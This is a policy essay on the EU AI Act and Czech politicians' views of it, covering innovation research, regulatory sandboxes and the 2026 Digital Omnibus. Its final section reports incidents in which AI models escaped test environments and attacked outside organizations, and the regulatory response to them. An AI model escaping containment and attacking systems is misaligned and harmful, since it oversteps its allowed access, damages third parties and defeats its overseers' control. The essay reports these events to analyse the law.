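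*The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the legal publisher Chambers, explains that Parliament's text of June 2023 departed significantly from that position. On live facial recognition, Charanzová was closer to the Council, which allowed exceptions for the police. Ivan Bartoš, the deputy prime minister who chaired the Council's final talks, also led the Czech Pirates, and the compromise he presented contained exceptions that his own party's MEPs opposed. Because a presidency has to find a majority among 27 governments, the text does not necessarily show what Bartoš wanted.

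When the Act entered into force in August 2024, Bartoš said it protected citizens, set a global standard and was not regulation in the traditional sense. In a report by the Czech news agency ČTK, published by European Newsroom, he also praised its sandboxes, which he expected to reduce entrepreneurs' initial costs. He was more enthusiastic about sandboxes than Charanzová ever was in public, which is further evidence that the Pirates are not simply the party of stricter rules.

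The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but each needs a national law to name its supervisory authorities and set out how they impose fines. The Czech industry ministry drafted one in 2025. *AI Act v ČR*, a public leaflet from the telecoms regulator ČTÚ, describes the draft as minimalist, with "absolutely no" gold-plating (adding national duties to those in an EU law). ČTÚ promises to guide companies rather than police them. It also makes two arguments that Charanzová had made, telling Czech developers that they can reach 450 million customers by meeting one set of requirements and that compliance will earn their clients' trust.

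A minimalist law can avoid adding duties for companies and make the authorities easier to deal with. It can't remove any duty that the AI Act itself imposes, so a Czech company with high-risk software has to meet the same requirements as a German one. Delay may leave companies unsure which authority is competent to answer their questions about the Act. Member states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025.

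The bill's current status is unclear. In March 2026 the government's AI envoy, Lukáš Kačena, still listed a working, unbureaucratic national framework for the AI Act among his aims, which suggests that the law was not yet in force. His presentation *AI jako priorita vlády* (Kačena 2026) best summarizes the policy of the present government, which Babiš has led since December 2025. Kačena wants to make the country the AI center of Central Europe. His plans include a regulatory sandbox, vouchers for companies' pilot projects, easier visas for AI specialists and a law on start-ups in 2027. He also supports the "28th regime", a proposed set of EU company rules that firms could choose instead of national ones.

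Little of this would have given Charanzová a reason to leave ANO. Kačena lists weak support for research, talented people moving abroad, dependence on foreign technology, and slow adoption of AI by companies and the state as Czech weaknesses, but he does not include EU regulation among them.

### Kovařík's criticism of the 2019–2024 laws

Ondřej Kovařík puts more of the blame on EU law. He was Charanzová's parliamentary assistant before serving as an MEP, elected for ANO, from 2019 to 2025. In his March 2026 policy paper *Pravidla digitální ekonomiky*, Kovařík (2026) counts about a hundred EU legislative proposals on digital services since 2010. The great majority date from 2019 to 2024, a period he calls a legislative "tsunami".

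He does not object to all of them. Laws that open up the single market, such as the one that abolished roaming charges, also cost companies money, but in his view few people see them as a needless burden. He says much the same of rules that protect competition. He mainly criticises detailed laws that impose overlapping duties on the same company. He names the DSA, the EU's data and cybersecurity laws and now the AI Act as the heaviest burdens. Small firms are often exempt from some duties, but he argues they still suffer more than large ones because they lack the staff and expertise to comply.

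Kovařík cites an estimate by the Czech Chamber of Commerce that administrative burdens cost Czech companies up to 72 billion crowns a year, about €3 billion. The estimate covers both national and EU rules across every industry, so it doesn't show how much the digital laws cost. Kovařík admits that their total cost is very hard to calculate. He wants anyone who proposes a law to estimate the cost of compliance, both for companies and for the authorities that enforce it.

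Kovařík opposes repealing the laws wholesale because he thinks this would fail politically and remove their benefits. He recommends rules based on principles rather than technical detail, wider use of sandboxes, and closer cooperation between government and business. He also thinks companies should engage more with draft laws, and cites a 2023 survey in which about two-thirds of Czech firms had no interest in commenting on them. Many wait until a law has passed and only then find that they have to comply with it.

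Much of this resembles what Charanzová said in 2020 about principles and the private sector, but her former assistant's paper differs from her record on two points and so should not be read as a statement of her views. She helped to negotiate the DSA, which he considers one of the most burdensome laws, and she defended its focus on large platforms. He also argues that the EU should not regulate AI the way it once set standards for industrial products, because an algorithm is not like a machine, whereas IMCO's 2016 robotics opinion, for which she was rapporteur, relied on common standards and product approval for robots and AI. She has made no known comment on his paper.

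## Whether EU rules hold back innovation

Charanzová and Kovařík both assumed that badly designed rules deprived Europe of new products and companies, but neither measured the loss. Economists have tried to measure it, mostly by studying the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since May 2018. The AI Act is too new to study in the same way, since most of its duties for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet.

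### Regulation and Europe's lag behind the US and China

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the most influential case that EU rules are one of the things holding back innovation. In his 2024 report to the Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, he wrote that about 70% of foundational AI models since 2017 had been developed in the US, and that the EU had around 100 laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He thought these rules were hardest on young companies. He also criticized the AI Act for placing extra duties on general-purpose models above a fixed level of computing power, which some leading models had already passed.

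Others have gone further. In early 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit that the EU was "late to the race" because its digital rules had held back progress, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*

Alexandra Geese, the German Green who defended safety rules in the AI Act debate of June 2023, blames investors' reluctance instead. Draghi's own figures partly support her. Start-ups can't train large models without money for chips, whatever the rules, and by his count the EU raises only 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% for the United States and 40% for China.

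The American law professor Anu Bradford also rejects regulation as the main explanation. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024) attributes the rise of American technology companies to deeper features of the US system that the EU has not managed to copy. These include a large unified market, plentiful risk capital, bankruptcy laws that let failed founders start again, and an ability to attract foreign talent.

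On the AI Act, the timing supports Bradford and Geese. American labs were already ahead when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. A law can deter investors before it takes effect, but the Act could not have done so before it was proposed, so it does not explain that lead. China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force, yet Europe is still said to be behind China. Britain has no AI Act, and its best-known AI lab, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014.

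Still, regulation can be one cause of the lag without being the main one. It may also be the easiest to change, because the EU can amend its own law in a year but can't quickly make Europeans more willing to take investment risks. And part of what Bradford describes is regulatory. A company that expands from Prague to Paris and Rome has to follow three sets of tax, labor and company law, which is close to the fragmentation that Charanzová complained of.

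Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, argue that a rule's effect on innovation depends on its design. They wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, with support from members including Amazon, Microsoft and several national regulators. They point out that Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders in mobile networks after the EU required a single standard, GSM, which the two companies had helped develop. By contrast, legislators hoped that the GDPR would produce a thriving European privacy technology industry, but it did not.

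Most of the research Meyers and de Streel cite concerns environmental rules. There is reasonable evidence that such rules steer innovation, for instance toward cleaner engines, and can trigger inventions companies would not otherwise have made. The claim that strict rules raise a company's overall productivity is more controversial. They write that rules can have these benefits only if companies have a realistic alternative to what they are doing now. A carbon price helps if a steel factory can switch to electric furnaces, but otherwise it mostly makes steel more expensive.

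For digital markets, the paper recommends ambitious goals, freedom over how to reach them, and a safe harbor, meaning official guidance that protects companies from punishment if they follow it. This is close to Charanzová's view, and the safe harbor would help a small developer who can't tell whether a chatbot notice is "clear" enough. But the paper offers no new measurement of the AI Act's costs.

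The best-known estimates of compliance costs predate the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4%. The study behind it, by Renda, Arroyo, Fanni and colleagues (2021), also estimated that a company without a quality management system (written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping) would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. Medical device makers usually have such a system already, but a start-up with one product may not, and setting one up could cost more than the product is worth.

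### What two studies of the GDPR found

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. The drop in new apps worries them more. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the attempts probably loses some future successes.

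The size of the effect is uncertain because the GDPR covers any app offered to Europeans, wherever its developer lives. The researchers therefore had no clean group of unaffected apps for comparison and relied mainly on the change over time. Many of the apps that left probably had few users. Some may have left because they made money by selling personal data, which the law was meant to discourage. The researchers did not estimate the value of the privacy that users gained.

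In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared investment in EU and American start-ups before and after May 2018. Relative to the American ones, EU start-ups had 17.6% fewer deals a week, and the average deal raised 39.6% less money. If that is right, regulation is one of the things that make investors reluctant, so Geese's explanation and Draghi's don't really conflict.

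The data end only a few months after the GDPR took effect, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would apply it. The comparison can also exaggerate the damage, because if a fund moves €1 million from Berlin to Boston, Europe loses €1 million but the gap between Europe and the United States grows by €2 million.

Neither result applies directly to the AI Act. Nearly every app handles some personal data, while most AI software falls in the lowest risk level, for which the Act sets no duties. The number of European AI start-ups should therefore fall less than the number of apps did. The effect could be larger for hiring, credit or medical software, because a high-risk system requires far more testing and paperwork than a privacy notice does. Regulation may also affect the type of innovation. Meyers and de Streel cite a German study by Blind, Niebel and Rammer in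 which the GDPR appears to have moved companies from radical to incremental innovation. These effects don't explain why Europe has so few of the largest AI models, which cost billions to build.

### How an AI sandbox works

Sandboxes are supposed to reduce these costs without lowering the standard. Articles 57 to 63 of the AI Act cover sandboxes and other help for small firms. Suppose a six-person start-up has built software that ranks job applicants, and doesn't know whether its tests for bias are good enough.

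It first applies to the national authority, which must use transparent and fair selection criteria and answer within three months, according to Article 58 as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Access is normally free for small firms. If the authority accepts the application, the two agree on a sandbox plan with its aims, methods, conditions and timetable.

The start-up then develops and tests its software under supervision, perhaps with a real employer. The authority helps it identify risks and explains what the Act requires. If a test shows that the software marks down women who have taken maternity leave, the start-up must fix this. If no effective fix is possible, the authority can suspend the test or end the company's participation, as WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) explains.

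At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and learned and, on request, certifies the activities the company completed successfully. The company can use both documents to help show that it complies, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Measures in Support of Innovation*. They do not replace the conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system needs before it goes on sale.

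According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, a company that cooperates in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act but can still face claims for damage. The protection covers other laws, such as the GDPR, only if the authorities responsible for them took part in the supervision and gave guidance.

This protection from fines may be worth less to a small company than it sounds. For small firms, the maximum fine for breaching high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million is protected from a fine of at most €60,000. It has no protection from discrimination claims by rejected applicants, which could exceed that amount. The authority's advice is probably more valuable.

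The remaining articles are narrower. Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for public-interest projects in fields such as health, energy or transport safety, so the hiring start-up wouldn't qualify. Articles 60 and 61 allow tests in real conditions outside a sandbox, generally with the informed consent of the people involved. Article 62 gives small firms priority access to sandboxes. Article 63 offers a simplified quality management system, at first only to companies with fewer than ten employees.

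### What sandboxes have achieved

The best-measured results of regulatory sandboxes come from finance. Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox in 2016, and Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020) studied its participants in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*. After entering, firms raised 15% more capital than firms that did not, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%.

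The firms in the sandbox might have raised the money anyway, because the regulator chose firms that it considered innovative and ready to test, and investors look for much the same qualities. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing early participants with firms that the regulator accepted later. Both groups had passed the same test, and the effect remained. But a firm may apply just when it is preparing to raise money, which would make the sandbox look more effective than it is. Investors may also have treated admission as an endorsement and moved their money from other start-ups, in which case the sector as a whole gained little.

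AI companies may benefit less from sandboxes, because most AI developers need no license. A payment firm often can't trade at all without one, so a sandbox can get it into a market it couldn't otherwise enter. The study also measured funding, and a sandbox that attracts investors could still let bad products reach the market.

*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites a World Bank warning that administrative burdens and a lack of resources can outweigh the benefits of sandboxes. National sandboxes may also differ in strictness, and companies could choose the most lenient.

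Europe has little experience with AI sandboxes. In August 2025 only Spain had one in operation, according to a count in Ahern's *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) that Marcelin reports. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. The number in operation has probably grown since. Spain began with 12 high-risk systems and used the experience to publish guidelines in December 2025 that also help companies that never took part. If all 27 member states ran a sandbox of that size, they could handle 324 systems at a time.

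The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline for national sandboxes to August 2027, so some may open only four months before the high-risk duties begin for hiring software. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to answer a start-up's application, the company will have one month left to test its product. The first sandboxes will come too late for many companies unless governments open them early.

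### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems, to December 2027, and by a year for AI built into products, to August 2028. According to its text, technical standards, national authorities and the arrangements for checking products were all behind schedule. The legislators also concluded that compliance had become more burdensome than they had expected, and that keeping the old date could significantly raise costs.

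This is a good argument because the AI Act, like IMCO's 2016 robotics opinion, depends on technical standards. Until those standards are available, a small developer has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means.

The Omnibus also changed some of the duties themselves. It let all small and medium-sized firms use the simplified quality management system, which addresses what may be a start-up's largest single cost. Several other concessions for small firms now extend to somewhat larger ones. Software that only adds convenience or improves a machine's performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people, so less of it is classed as high-risk. The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. Companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI rather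 than ensure it.

One change adds to the obligations of large developers. If a start-up turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider has to supply technical documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by stating clearly that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and many large developers may do so.

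Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna, speaking for the Council of the EU, said the law would help innovation by bringing legal certainty and more uniform application. Czech governments had also wanted simpler rules.

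### What lighter or later duties may cost

In March 2026, during negotiations, the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* criticized how the Commission had prepared the proposal. The Commission had promised better regulation, which requires an impact assessment, but it did not carry one out, on the grounds that the changes were technical. It estimated that the whole digital package, which also covers data and cybersecurity, would save businesses €5 billion by 2029, but it did not estimate what anyone would lose.

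The Centre's best example concerns companies that judge their own systems exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission wanted to stop requiring them to register these systems in a public database. This would have saved €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total, which implies about 1,500 companies. If an inspector's time costs €50 an hour, the saving disappears once the authority spends two extra hours per company finding out who claims to be exempt. Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty and simplified it, so either this criticism persuaded them or they already shared it.

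Another of the Centre's points still applies to the final law. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had already spent the money, while those that waited gained 16 months. If companies expect the EU to postpone its deadlines, it makes sense for them to prepare late, and they will again be unready when the new date comes. The Centre also feared that looser rules would strengthen foreign technology giants in markets they already dominate. That is plausible, but small European vendors of high-risk software also gain from the delay, and nobody has shown who gains more.

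The people who lose are harder to count. If a biased program rejects someone for a job in early 2027, that person can still use discrimination and privacy law. But the employer may not have the records that the AI Act would have required, and without them the applicant may never learn that the program was biased.

The delay will have some effect even after it ends. Under the European Parliament and Council text, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date may keep selling the same model afterward without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A vendor could launch a product in November 2027 to qualify for this exemption and then avoid improving it. AI software usually needs frequent updates, so the exemption's reach depends largely on which changes regulators consider significant.

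### The AI agents that escaped from tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic's later account, described four incidents. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to MLex (2026), another incident involving OpenAI's models and a German website had become public by early September.

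The postponed duties are unrelated to this because they cover uses such as hiring and lending. Separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, govern companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of control and cyber offense. On paper, those risks match what happened fairly well.

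But the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers a test that was meant to stay inside a laboratory but didn't. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act can't become a "regulatory black hole" once an agent operates in the real world. The Commission said that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, said this was not enough for legal certainty. He thinks the EU would have to update the law if the exemption were read broadly.

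A research exemption makes sense because if experimental models counted as products, a university group would need a compliance department before it could train one. Charanzová also wanted the Act to exclude AI developed solely for scientific research. The legislators seem to have assumed that an unreleased model can't hurt outsiders. That was reasonable for software that only responds to user input, but it no longer holds for agents that can act on their own.

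The Commission has moved cautiously. By 31 July it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). It could not have fined anyone when the first incidents happened, because its power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August. Later that month it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

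OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews, cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One subject of the requests was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. A company can be fined just for refusing such a request or giving misleading answers, a lawyer told The Next Web.

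On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing, although Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office can't restrict a model and can do no more than impose fines. But recalling a model doesn't help much if nobody has released it. A duty to test dangerous models in secure conditions, whether or not the company plans to sell them, might have helped, but it is unclear whether the Act contains one.
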